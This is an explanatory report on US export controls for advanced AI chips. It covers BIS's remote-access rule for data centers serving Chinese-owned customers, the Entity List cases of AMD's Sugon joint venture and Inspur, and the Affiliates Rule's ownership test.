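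Splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the control if the buildings are "linked data centers", meaning sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Suppose an operator gives a Chinese customer access to 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. If it runs the two sites as one pool, the total is 12,665,600 TPP and the control applies. If the sites share nothing, each is at about half the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for D:5 customers separate from the rest.

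It is less clear whether an operator with many small D:5 customers should count their TPP separately or together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question unresolved. If ten unrelated Chinese startups used 100 H100s each, each would have 1,583,200 TPP, and together they would have 15,832,000. The threshold refers to access for "companies", in the plural, so a cautious operator would use the combined figure.

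### Parents, controllers and customers' customers

The ultimate-parent test is based on the company at the top of the ownership chain. A Singapore firm owned by a Cayman Islands holding company, which is owned by a group in Shenzhen, is a D:5 company. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, the test doesn't require anyone in the chain to be on a restricted list.

A note to the section makes the test harder to apply. Under it, BIS expects data centers to check whether "direct or indirect ownership or control" of a customer lies with anyone located or based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as quoted in National Law Review. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include whoever controls a company, as well as whoever owns it. If so, a firm with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder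 who can veto its decisions might be a D:5 company. Even if not, the data center must still find out about the shareholder, and the chip supplier must then decide what the information means.

The control can also apply when the data center's customer has no connection with China. In the preamble, BIS interprets access "for" a D:5 company to include renting to someone else who trains AI models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence".) The last category, providing models, is very broad. For example, an American developer might rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia to run a chatbot for customers throughout Asia, including the Singapore office of a Chinese bank. It's unclear whether all 5,000 chips would count towards the threshold or only the small share of their capacity that the bank uses, which could determine whether the data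 center needs a licence.

### What a seller must ask and tell its buyer

A chip seller must now look at how a data center screens its own customers, as well as screening the data center itself. BIS expects the seller to obtain enough information about those checks to show that it had no knowledge of a restricted use, and to be able to hand that information over. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide, so data centers in countries with no special licence requirement can expect the same questions.

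If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides" the seller with knowledge. Ordinarily, BIS would have to show that the seller knew the truth or avoided learning it. Under the new rule, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence.

This will be awkward for data centers that provide only space, power and cooling, which is how YTL describes its co-location service in Johor. The owner of such a data center may not know who rents the processors in it, and being unable to answer has the same effect as refusing. The seller would have to get the information from the tenant that operates the servers. Many operators have also promised their customers confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend those contracts, and that their customers may have to do the same with their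 own.

Sellers must also warn the recipient when they ship items that need no licence. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) locates this duty in § 744.24(e). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must state that using the items to give D:5 companies more than 12,000,000 TPP will require a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers them for that purpose must obtain it. Another National Law Review alert adds that the seller must tell the recipient to follow BIS's "know your customer" guidance. The duty began on November 19, so owners of older chips may never have received such a notice, but the rule still applies to them.

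### How a chip that never moves can come to need a licence

Section 744.24 applies to installed chips because BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer (in-country). Whoever has the chips needs the licence, even if they played no part in importing them.

Suppose a Malaysian data center owns 3,000 H100s, which it bought in 2025 without needing a licence. It rents 1,000 of them to a Singapore firm and has no D:5 customers. In March 2027, a group based in Shanghai buys the Singapore firm. The firm keeps the same staff and runs the same programs on the same machines, but the data center is now providing a D:5 company with 1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000 TPP.

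The operator needs a licence to keep serving the customer. It has no grace period, because the rule gives one only to data centers that were already serving D:5 companies when BIS published it. While the application is pending, the operator could take back 243 of the chips the customer has paid for, leaving 757, or 11,984,824 TPP, just below the threshold. Unless the contract allows this, the operator may have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the EAR. A sensible new contract would require customers to give notice before any change of ownership and would let the operator suspend service if it needs a licence.

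BIS would probably say that the prohibited use, supplying a D:5 company above the threshold, began on the day the purchase closed, even if the operator objects that it hasn't transferred anything and that only the end user's shareholders have changed. Because the rule requires knowledge, an operator that had sensible checks in place and learned of the purchase a week later would have a good defence for that week, but not for continuing to supply the company afterwards.

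The original seller has far fewer obligations. Its 2025 sale remains lawful, and it does not have to apply for a licence for the operator. But the purchase affects its next delivery, because the threshold depends on how much computing power the data center provides to D:5 companies, not on the size of the shipment. If the operator kept all 1,000 chips running for the firm, the seller would need a licence to send even one replacement processor to that data center. If the operator continued without a licence and the seller knew, General Prohibition Ten would also bar the seller from servicing the chips involved.

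Lawyers differ on whether the seller must keep monitoring after delivery. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a "continuing monitoring obligation", under which a party that later learns of a restricted use may have to give notice and seek authorisation. Morrison Foerster and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the control depends on what a party knows at the time of its own transaction. Their reading fits better with the required notice, which states that the buyer is responsible for the licence. Even under that reading, a supplier with regular orders from a data center will have to repeat its questions before each shipment, which in practice is close to monitoring.

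### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

The rule would apply differently if the Shanghai group had bought the Singapore firm in September 2026, because the data center would already have been serving a D:5 company when the rule appeared. A separate provision, § 744.24(b)(3), gives such data centers 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The period ends on February 17, 2027, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just an application that BIS is still considering.

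The provision applies to data centers that supply a "significant volume of compute power", a term the rule does not define. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect this to mean more than 12,000,000 TPP, as in the main control. If BIS meant a lower threshold, some operators could miss the deadline without realising it applied to them.

WilmerHale points out a more basic problem, that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. A data center that keeps serving the same customer in the same way hasn't exported anything, and its use of the chips hasn't changed since the rule took effect. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is that the data center will "face future export restrictions". This sounds more like a threat to cut off new chips than a penalty for using old ones, but it may put just as much pressure on an operator that needs regular deliveries.

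### Five countries, monthly reports and the United Arab Emirates

BIS also requires a licence for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer's intended use. The requirement applies to transfers within each country too, so a Malaysian company now needs a licence to sell its used servers to another Malaysian company. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

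BIS will decide these applications case by case, considering how effective the destination's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A Malaysian buyer's chance of approval therefore depends partly on what the Malaysian government does. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use. Comparing those figures could be useful, because a site that has imported thousands of processors but uses little electricity is either storing them or no longer has them. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, among other measures.

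Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports under a new § 743.10. Each report has to cover:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

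The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that ships on the last day of a month may have to file by the next day. A server maker that doesn't know its customer's ultimate parent will have to find out before it ships. The Bureau of Industry and Security has posted filing instructions on its website and warns that they may change.

Over time, the reports should give BIS a list of the chips delivered to American-owned data centers in these countries. Inspectors have lacked such a list for many earlier sales. It will not show where the chips went after delivery. The exemption also does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company that gives a Chinese customer remote use of 1,000 H100s in Johor still has to comply with § 744.24.

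Only some law firms mention the United Arab Emirates, probably because the rule largely preserves an arrangement from earlier in the year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* reports that in July 2026 BIS moved the country into a more favourable group and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The new rule's general licence requirement covers several country groups but not that one, so BIS named the Emirates separately to avoid exempting every buyer there. A&O Shearman explains that a licence is needed there only where the July rule would already require one, and that BIS will presume approval. Holland & Knight lists this as a new requirement, which matches the regulation's wording, but a company the US has not approved is probably in much the same position as in the summer.

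### BIS's claim about the 2023 rule

The most retroactive part of the rule is BIS's interpretation of § 744.23(a)(3), which since November 2023 has controlled exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in Macau or a D:5 country, or with its ultimate parent there. BIS now says this control "has never been limited" to cases where such an entity receives the chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies it where a D:5 company was the buyer behind the transaction, or remotely used more than half of a data center's "total compute". BIS says companies that violated the control under this interpretation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

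The two controls catch different data centers, because one measures the amount of computing power and the other measures a customer's share of it:

| H100s at the site | Rented to one Chinese company | New § 744.24 | BIS's reading of § 744.23(a)(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 (4.7 million TPP, 60 percent) | Below the threshold | Covered |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP, 10 percent) | Covered | Not covered |
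| 1,400 | 757 (12.0 million TPP, 54 percent) | Just below the threshold | Covered |

Under the last row, an operator that carefully limits a Chinese customer to 757 chips could still need a licence if those chips make up most of the operator's compute. It's unclear what "total compute" covers when an operator has several halls or linked sites. For example, a customer with 60 percent of one hall might have only 5 percent of the network.

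BIS has a reasonable argument from the wording, because exporting something "for" a company is broader than exporting it "to" that company. If a Chinese firm commissions a data center in Johor and reserves all of it for ten years, it is natural to say that the chips went there for that firm. The reading is more strained when a data center bought its chips for general use and a Chinese customer later rented 51 percent of them. The phrase "for an entity" doesn't suggest a 50 percent threshold, and a company reading it in 2024 could hardly have guessed where BIS would set one.

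In 2009 BIS advised that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, reasoning that the provider doesn't ship or transmit anything controlled to the user. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The advice suggests the opposite of the new reading but does not quite contradict it, since a rental can be free of controls while the earlier shipment of the chips still needs a licence. But companies reasonably took the advice to mean that a lawful data center could choose its customers, and BIS did not correct them for three years after the 2023 rule.

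More recent guidance doesn't help BIS much either. On May 31, 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) summarises this as a requirement that applies wherever "the entity receiving the items" is located, but a company that only rents computing power receives no items.

In an enforcement case over chips shipped between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS would also have to show that the provision in force on the date of shipment covered remote users. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the license requirement for the most powerful chips, such as the H100, out of § 744.23, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. In June 2026, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to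 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* cited § 742.6 for it. BIS would presumably argue that the move did not change the requirement's meaning.

Many suppliers would have a defence even if BIS is reading the text correctly. End-use controls generally depend on what a company knew when it shipped, and a server maker that sold to a general-purpose cloud company in 2024 may not have known who would rent the machines. The most exposed companies are those that knew a Chinese customer had reserved most of a site before the chips arrived. Megaspeed, for example, made its deal with Alibaba before its subsidiaries began importing chips. On BIS's reading, those imports needed a licence if Alibaba was to take more than half of a data center's capacity. Nvidia considered the Alibaba commitment when it vetted Megaspeed, so it could not easily claim that it didn't know about the customer, though it may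 not have known the share.

If such companies self-disclose as requested, they would reduce any penalty but also give BIS the details of conduct that a court might find legal. A company could disclose the facts while denying any violation, and its lawyers may well recommend this if the sums are large.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports every part of the new rule, because renting out computing power is a service. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had backed to gain authority over remote access, has not become law.

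BIS's authority is strongest when a company ships a new chip to a data center, since that is plainly an export and the agency has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. It is weaker when the rule treats an existing rental as a "transfer" because the customer has a new owner, and weakest when BIS requires a licence from a data center that has only continued a service it began before the rule. An operator outside the United States could challenge the rule on those grounds, but it would be suing the agency that decides whether it can get more chips.

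If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act with the defence package, the act might give BIS firmer authority over remote access in future, but it would not settle what "for an entity" meant in 2023.

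## Later listings and earlier deals: AMD's Chinese joint venture and Inspur

Unlike the remote access rule, which covers a whole class of data centers, an addition to the Entity List affects one named company, often from the day BIS announces it, when suppliers may be halfway through a contract. The effects can vary greatly, as they did for two Chinese server groups. In 2019 BIS listed Sugon and the companies in its joint venture with the American chip designer AMD, cutting off a deal that AMD had discussed with the US government in advance. In 2023 BIS listed the parent company of Inspur, a much bigger buyer of American chips, but left the subsidiaries off the list for another two years.

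### What a listing changes at each stage of a deal

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. To add a company, it needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Suppliers can't count on a quick reversal, because the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2019) notice that listed Sugon.

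An American server maker could be partway through a large contract when BIS lists its customer under the same terms it applied to Inspur's subsidiaries on March 25, 2025.

| Stage of the deal | Position after the listing |
|---|---|
| Servers the customer already has | The sale remains lawful and the customer can keep using them |
| Servers on their way, in a shipment that needed no licence | The shipment can go ahead until April 24 |
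| Servers ordered, or even paid for, but still in a warehouse | The supplier needs a licence |
| Servers due under a licence the supplier already holds | The listing notice doesn't mention them |
| Spare parts, private software updates and technical help | The supplier needs a licence |

A savings clause, a standard paragraph that lets some transactions finish under the old terms, covers goods that were "en route aboard a carrier" on the day of the listing to fill an actual order. Servers on a truck to the airport qualify, but servers still on the loading dock don't, even if the customer has paid for them. The clauses in the 2019 and 2023 notices had no end date. The 2025 clause ran for 30 days, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a similar cut-off in another listing.

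The clause covers only shipments that previously needed no licence or used a licence exception, so the notice's wording seems to leave a supplier's existing licence valid after the listing. However, § 750.8 of the EAR lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, so a supplier would be wise to ask BIS before relying on one.

A listing affects machines that the customer already owns mainly by restricting support for them. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explained after the Sugon listing that no supplier anywhere could send the listed companies any commodity, software or technology subject to the EAR without a licence. A replacement processor is a commodity, a firmware fix is software, and an engineer's unpublished advice about a fault can be technology. The EAR have licence exceptions for one-for-one replacement parts and for software updates that only correct errors, but BIS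 made no exceptions available for Sugon. If a listed customer sent a broken server back to the United States, the supplier could repair it but would need a licence to return it.

The seller can still give the customer some help. Software that a company publishes for anyone to download and pass on is generally outside the EAR. Because the original sale was lawful, General Prohibition Ten doesn't apply, so a technician could in principle do the small amount of work on a modern AI server that involves no controlled parts, software or technology.

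The Entity List also restricts goods and know-how but not money, which turned out to matter for AMD. A listed customer can still pay its old invoices, and a supplier can still own shares in a listed company.

### AMD's joint venture with Sugon

In February 2016, AMD agreed to license its x86 technology, the processor design used in most servers, to a venture involving Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker and military supplier. AMD was short of cash, and the deal was worth $293 million in licence fees plus royalties on future chips. *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes an unusual structure of two linked companies. AMD controlled the company that held the licence and managed production, while its Chinese partner controlled the company that designed and sold the final products.

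The resulting processor, Dhyana, resembled AMD's EPYC server chips but lacked their encryption technology, which would have required an export licence. Some security officials believed AMD had designed the joint venture's structure to get around American rules. AMD said it chose the structure for business and technical reasons and set it up to comply with the rules.

In a statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, AMD says it began briefing the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies in 2015 and that none objected. It also says that Commerce told it, before it transferred anything, that the technology was not restricted. An AMD spokesperson said in CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations* that the company had licensed only one generation of processor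 core, with lower performance than its first EPYC chips.

O'Keeffe and Spegele's sources remember more resistance. Shortly before AMD announced the deal, Pentagon officials learned of a presentation in China that promoted it as a way to make the country a leader in processors. They soon looked for ways to undo the deal and repeatedly asked AMD to submit it to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. AMD refused, arguing that the committee had no jurisdiction over this kind of venture, and the Treasury, which leads the committee, eventually agreed. In June 2017 Commerce wrote to AMD that it suspected the deal violated export controls, and AMD replied that it was complying.

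The two accounts could both be true, since officials may have raised no objection in 2015 and become alarmed in 2016, when they saw how the Chinese partners described the project. Fortune (2019) reported that AMD accused the Journal of factual errors and that the newspaper stood by its story. Neither account shows that AMD broke the law, but AMD knew by mid-2017 at the latest that officials objected.

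Even the clearest advance answer from Commerce would have given AMD limited protection. Commerce had told AMD whether this technology needed a licence under the rules of the time, but it had not promised to keep AMD's partners off the Entity List. The EAR contain no procedure for obtaining such a promise.

BIS announced the listing on Friday, June 21, 2019, and it took effect on Monday, June 24. It covered five organisations. Two were Sugon and a computing institute owned by the Chinese military. The other three were connected with the AMD deal: Higon, which was AMD's direct partner, and two companies in Chengdu, one that designed x86 server chips and one that worked on chip production. The production company appears to be the one that AMD controlled. If so, AMD now needed a licence to send technology to its own subsidiary, with a presumption that BIS would refuse.

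BIS listed Sugon for its own conduct, as the company had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers. It listed the other three companies because of their ownership. Sugon owned most of Higon, which had stakes in both Chengdu companies, and the committee considered these ties enough to create a significant risk. BIS did not accuse any of the three of misusing AMD's technology in the notice.

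### What AMD stopped and what it kept

AMD said it had restricted sales to and purchases from the listed companies and had taken steps to prevent any further transfer of technology. O'Keeffe and Spegele wrote that the listing "effectively forces AMD to unwind the deal", and Fortune also described the venture as effectively over. In a narrower sense it continued, since AMD's annual report for 2020 still referred to its equity in two joint ventures with Higon and to expected royalties from their products. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2019), the quarterly report that covers the listing, shows a $60 million licensing gain for the first half of the year, all of it from the first quarter, before the listing. The second quarter ended only five days after the listing took effect, so the absence of a gain in that quarter is little evidence of the listing's effect.

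AMD had also received most of its payment by the time of the listing. Tom's Hardware, using an analyst's figures, puts AMD's licensing revenue from the venture at $226 million for 2016 to 2018. The $60 million from early 2019 brings the total to $286 million, close to the full $293 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had confirmed a few weeks before the listing that the company was not licensing any newer designs to its partners.

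The Chinese side had also received most of what the deal promised it. Dhyana chips were already in production, and Sugon had used them to build a very powerful supercomputer. Experts told O'Keeffe and Spegele that the listing would make later generations difficult to develop, and that it was unclear whether the partners could keep making the existing chip without AMD's help. A listing can stop further transfers of know-how, but engineers keep what they have already learned. The date of a listing therefore matters more for licensing deals than for server sales, since servers wear out and need parts.

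### Inspur's parent goes on the list in 2023

Inspur was a much larger customer. It was the world's third-biggest server maker in 2022. It spent about $2.5 billion on Intel components in 2019, according to TechNode (2020). Many of China's big cloud companies, including Alibaba's and Tencent's, used its hardware.

Inspur's suppliers had an early warning in June 2020, when the Pentagon put it on a list of 20 companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The list did not require export licences, but Intel briefly stopped shipping to Inspur. An Intel spokeswoman, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, said Intel had to adjust its supply chain to comply with American law. Shipments had resumed by July 3.

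On March 2, 2023, BIS put Inspur Group Co., Ltd. on the Entity List for acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation. *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) set a presumption of denial and gave Inspur the "footnote 4" label, which BIS later left off Megaspeed's listing. The notice named only the group's parent company, but the chip makers' main customer was a subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, which had nearly $10 billion in sales in 2021.

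At the time, BIS treated a listed company's subsidiaries as separate companies, so a listing did not automatically cover them. (The Affiliates Rule later tried to change this.) *Nvidia, AMD grapple with latest U.S. curbs on China's Inspur* (Freifeld and Nellis, 2023) reported that suppliers were struggling to decide how to treat Inspur's subsidiaries a few days after the listing. A Commerce spokesperson said that shipments to related companies "constitute a 'red flag' due to the risk of diversion", and that Commerce was reviewing the entry and would update it as appropriate.

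### What suppliers could sell to the subsidiaries

In practice, a supplier could sell to an unlisted Inspur subsidiary if it met three conditions. First, it had to establish that the listed parent was not the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. Second, it had to resolve the red flag by finding out where the goods would go and why they would not end up with the parent. Third, the product had to be one that did not need a licence for China. This ruled out Nvidia's most powerful processors, which had needed a licence since October 2022, but not ordinary Intel and AMD server processors or, at first, the weaker AI chips that Nvidia designed to stay below the thresholds.

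The first two conditions were hard to meet because the subsidiary shared its parent's corporate address, so a supplier shipping there could hardly be certain which company would receive the goods. Within days of the listing, the subsidiary proposed a new address. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a September 2026 New York Times investigation, reports that Inspur registered its main business at a building down the road. When a reporter visited in 2026, a security guard said that few people worked there and that Inspur was based at the industrial park nearby. The move made the paperwork cleaner but did not make diversion less likely, so a careful supplier should have given it little weight.

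The chip makers said very little about their decisions. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told Freifeld and Nellis that many of his clients in the industry had paused shipments to the subsidiaries while they assessed the situation. AMD said it was seeking clarification. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company would follow export controls closely but did not say whether it had stopped shipping. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Is About to Lose Two Major HPC Partners in China* gives a fuller version of her remarks, in which she described Inspur as a partner that set up computers for Nvidia's end customers and said Nvidia would look for others to do so. If it did, the listing would have taken business from Inspur without necessarily reducing what Chinese customers could buy.

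Intel had been selling to the subsidiary, so the 2023 listing of the parent still allowed those sales, according to The New York Times. BusinessLIVE's *Dozens more Chinese entities added to US export blacklist, including Inspur units* (2025) reports that when BIS listed the subsidiaries, Reuters could not immediately determine whether American companies had kept supplying them. Nvidia declined to comment and AMD did not respond. The public record therefore contains much less information about what suppliers did in those two years than about what they were allowed to do.

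### The subsidiaries and the affiliate in California

On March 25, 2025, BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List, five in mainland China and Hong Kong and one in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says they contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American items. BIS set a "policy of denial" for licence applications, which is stricter than the presumption of denial that applied to the parent. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* says Inspur obtained restricted hardware illegally, but the BIS notice does not make that claim or accuse any supplier of breaking the rules.

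BIS did not list Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, which had operated in California under the Inspur name until it changed its name after the 2023 listing. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records. Megaspeed was one of the recipients. Yeni Şafak's *Chinese-owned firms in US buy Nvidia's most advanced AI chips*, citing a CBS News investigation, reported that Aivres was still an Nvidia "elite" partner, the highest tier, in November 2026.

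This trade could be lawful even though Aivres's parent is a listed Chinese company. When Nvidia or a server maker sells to Aivres in California, nothing leaves the country, so there is no export. Aivres then made the export itself, and before November 19, 2026, shipping a server to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally needed no licence. It would have been illegal for Aivres to buy restricted products on behalf of its listed parent, but selling to a data center in Malaysia does not clearly amount to doing so. American officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, and nobody has announced a finding against it. An Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times that the company sells to well-known partners who work with it to ensure that sales comply with export rules.

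Aivres was still not on the Entity List in late November 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Is Nvidia selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in California?*. Adding it might change less than expected, because the list doesn't restrict sales within the United States. The November rule probably does more, because Aivres now needs a licence to ship covered chips to Malaysia or Singapore unless the recipient is American-owned. Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester have urged Commerce to tighten the rules on sales to American subsidiaries of Chinese-owned companies, according to UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny*.

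Maginfra, a Chinese government-owned firm, shows the limits of listing companies by name. It was created in 2025 down the street from Inspur's headquarters and imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. The New York Times found that many of its patents came from inventors who had worked for Inspur, and that its Malaysian supplier also did business with Inspur companies. But Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper, and the import records don't identify the chips. In 2026 the US government approved a licence for Maginfra to buy Nvidia's H200s.

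### Why the two listings had such different effects

AMD had briefed several agencies before it signed, yet its deal stopped within a weekend. Inspur's suppliers had far less reassurance, only a warning about red flags and a promised review, but could keep selling to its main subsidiary for two more years. This difference arose mainly because BIS named AMD's joint-venture companies in 2019 but did not name Inspur's subsidiaries in 2023. In 2019, BIS considered Sugon's ownership of the joint-venture companies reason enough to list them. Inspur's subsidiaries were at least as closely connected to their parent, and BIS has not publicly explained why it waited to list them.

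The Sugon listing was also incomplete. The March 2025 notice that listed the Inspur subsidiaries added Nettrix, Suma Technology and two other companies that had provided Sugon with significant manufacturing capabilities. BIS had listed Sugon almost six years earlier.

AMD's position was easier in one way, because although it lost the business, it knew exactly which companies it could no longer deal with. Inspur's suppliers still had a legal way to sell to a large customer, but they risked BIS later deciding that they had ignored a red flag. A supplier that stopped selling may have lost the business to a less careful competitor. BIS could have removed much of this uncertainty by finishing its review in weeks, whichever way it decided.

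### Notice and wind-down periods

BIS normally lists companies without warning. The Export Control Reform Act exempts listing rules from the usual requirements for public comment and a delayed effective date, according to the 2019, 2023 and 2025 notices. Sugon's listing took effect three days after BIS announced it, and recent listings have left even less time. The Megaspeed listing took effect as soon as the government made the text available for public inspection, before formally publishing it, according to Qazinform.

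The best argument for this practice is that a customer given notice would stock up. At its 2019 rate of spending, Inspur could have bought more than $400 million of Intel parts in 60 days. Listed organisations also adapt quickly. BIS said in the Sugon notice that China's National University of Defense Technology, which it had listed in 2015, had since bought items under another name and through four other addresses. Advance notice would let a company set up such arrangements before the restriction began.

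Suppliers can reply that BIS has chosen to allow wind-down periods in other cases. Soon after listing the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, it issued a temporary general licence, which permits specified transactions for a limited time, as Winston & Strawn (2019) noted when Sugon was listed. It issued another with the Affiliates Rule, allowing certain dealings with newly covered companies until November 28, 2025 (Federal Register). Suppliers can also point out that the government had worried about AMD's venture for three years before acting. Another two months would have made little difference to the technology China had gained, though it might have let AMD's engineers help the partners finish work they could not do alone.

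A wind-down period is much easier to justify for support than for new chips. Sending a listed customer another thousand processors defeats the purpose of listing it. A security fix adds no computing power, and a chip maker's firmware fixes often reach servers through the company that built them, so the people who need a fix may be customers of the listed company who have done nothing wrong. With each listing, BIS could issue a standard temporary licence that covered security fixes and the return of repaired equipment but excluded new hardware. It could withhold this licence where the customer's own machines serve a military, because keeping a weapons laboratory's computer running also supports the laboratory's work.

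## The Affiliates Rule and restrictions that follow ownership

When BIS lists only a parent company, the parent's subsidiaries can keep buying, as Inspur's did for two years. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to stop this. Under the rule, the restrictions on a listed party also apply to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, even if BIS has never named that company. BIS put the rule into force on September 29, 2025, suspended it six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027.

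### From separate companies to a 50 percent test

Before the rule, a listing applied to the named company and to any part of it that was not a separate, or "legally distinct", company. A branch office fell under the listing even if it traded under another name, but a subsidiary did not. Most listings also applied in only one country, and only three entries on the Entity List applied worldwide. In the Federal Register notice that introduced the rule, BIS gave the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not stop a supplier from selling to that office unless BIS had listed the office too, or the supplier had information that the goods were for the company in China.

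The Affiliates Rule makes every listing apply in all foreign countries. It also extends listings to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". The rule counts owners that are on the Entity List, on BIS's separate list of military end users, or under some of the Treasury's sanctions programmes. It doesn't count owners on the Unverified List. It also doesn't count owners under denial orders, because BIS has another procedure for their related companies.

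The test measures ownership, not control. If a listed company owns 40 percent of a customer and appoints most of its directors, the rule does not cover the customer, although BIS treats the connection as a red flag. BIS can still list such a customer by name.

Restrictions pass from a company BIS lists to the companies it owns, but not to its parent or the parent's other subsidiaries. When the rule returns, Megaspeed's listing will automatically cover any foreign company in which Megaspeed owns at least half. It will not cover a new company set up by Megaspeed's owner unless BIS has also listed the owner.

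The rule covers only foreign companies, so it would not have affected Aivres, Inspur's affiliate in California. BIS gives no detailed reason for excluding U.S. companies.

The rule matters less for AI chips because a customer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China already needs a licence for covered chips, whether or not anyone in the ownership chain is on a list. It matters more for the ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and spare parts that a data center also needs. It also matters for customers whose listed owners are outside China, as Megaspeed is, and for joint ventures with no obvious ultimate parent.

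### Three ownership charts

In each of these charts, BIS has not named the customer on any list, the customer is outside the United States, and the supplier is selling an ordinary server that would otherwise need no licence.

| Who owns the customer | With the rule in force | With the rule suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company A owns 30 percent and listed company B owns 20 percent | The supplier needs a licence | No licence needed, but the supplier must check that the server won't go to A or B |
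| Listed company A owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of the customer | The supplier needs a licence | No licence needed, with the same check for A |
| A parent owns 80 percent, and BIS lists the parent between the first shipment and the second | First shipment lawful; the second needs a licence | Both can go ahead, with a check before the second that the server won't go to the parent |

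In the first chart, the stakes add up to 30 + 20 = 50 percent, which is just enough for the rule to apply. A and B don't have to be working together, or even know about each other. The supplier would need a licence even if the other half of the shares belonged to a respectable investor who runs the company. If B sold one percentage point, the total would fall to 49 percent and the rule would no longer cover the customer.

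Because A owns more than half of the holding company in the chain, the rule treats the holding company as if BIS had listed it and counts its whole 50 percent stake in the customer. The rule does not multiply the stakes, though A's economic interest in the customer is only 60 percent of 50 percent, or 30 percent. BIS uses the same method in an example where two listed companies together own exactly half of a third company, which owns half of a fourth. The rule covers the fourth company too, though the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only a quarter.

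If A owned 49 percent of the holding company, which in turn owned all of the customer, A would have a 49 percent economic interest in the customer and the rule would not apply. So a customer in which a listed company has a 30 percent interest can need a licence when one in which it has a 49 percent interest does not.

Some ownership structures are harder to assess. Suppose A owns 20 percent of the customer directly and 40 percent of a holding company that owns the other 80 percent. Multiplying along the chain gives A 20 + 32 = 52 percent. But A owns less than half of the holding company, so the holding company is not itself under the rule and its stake may not count. The text favours counting only A's direct 20 percent, because it passes restrictions down through companies that are themselves restricted. BIS gives no example like this, so a cautious supplier would ask BIS before shipping.

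The third chart matters most for long contracts. The rule applies to future listings as well as existing ones, so the customer becomes restricted on the day BIS lists its parent, even if the supplier checked the parent carefully before signing and found nothing wrong. The notice won't name the customer, so someone at the supplier has to see the parent's name in the Federal Register and remember that it owns a company with an outstanding order. The savings clause in that listing determines whether servers already in transit can still be delivered.

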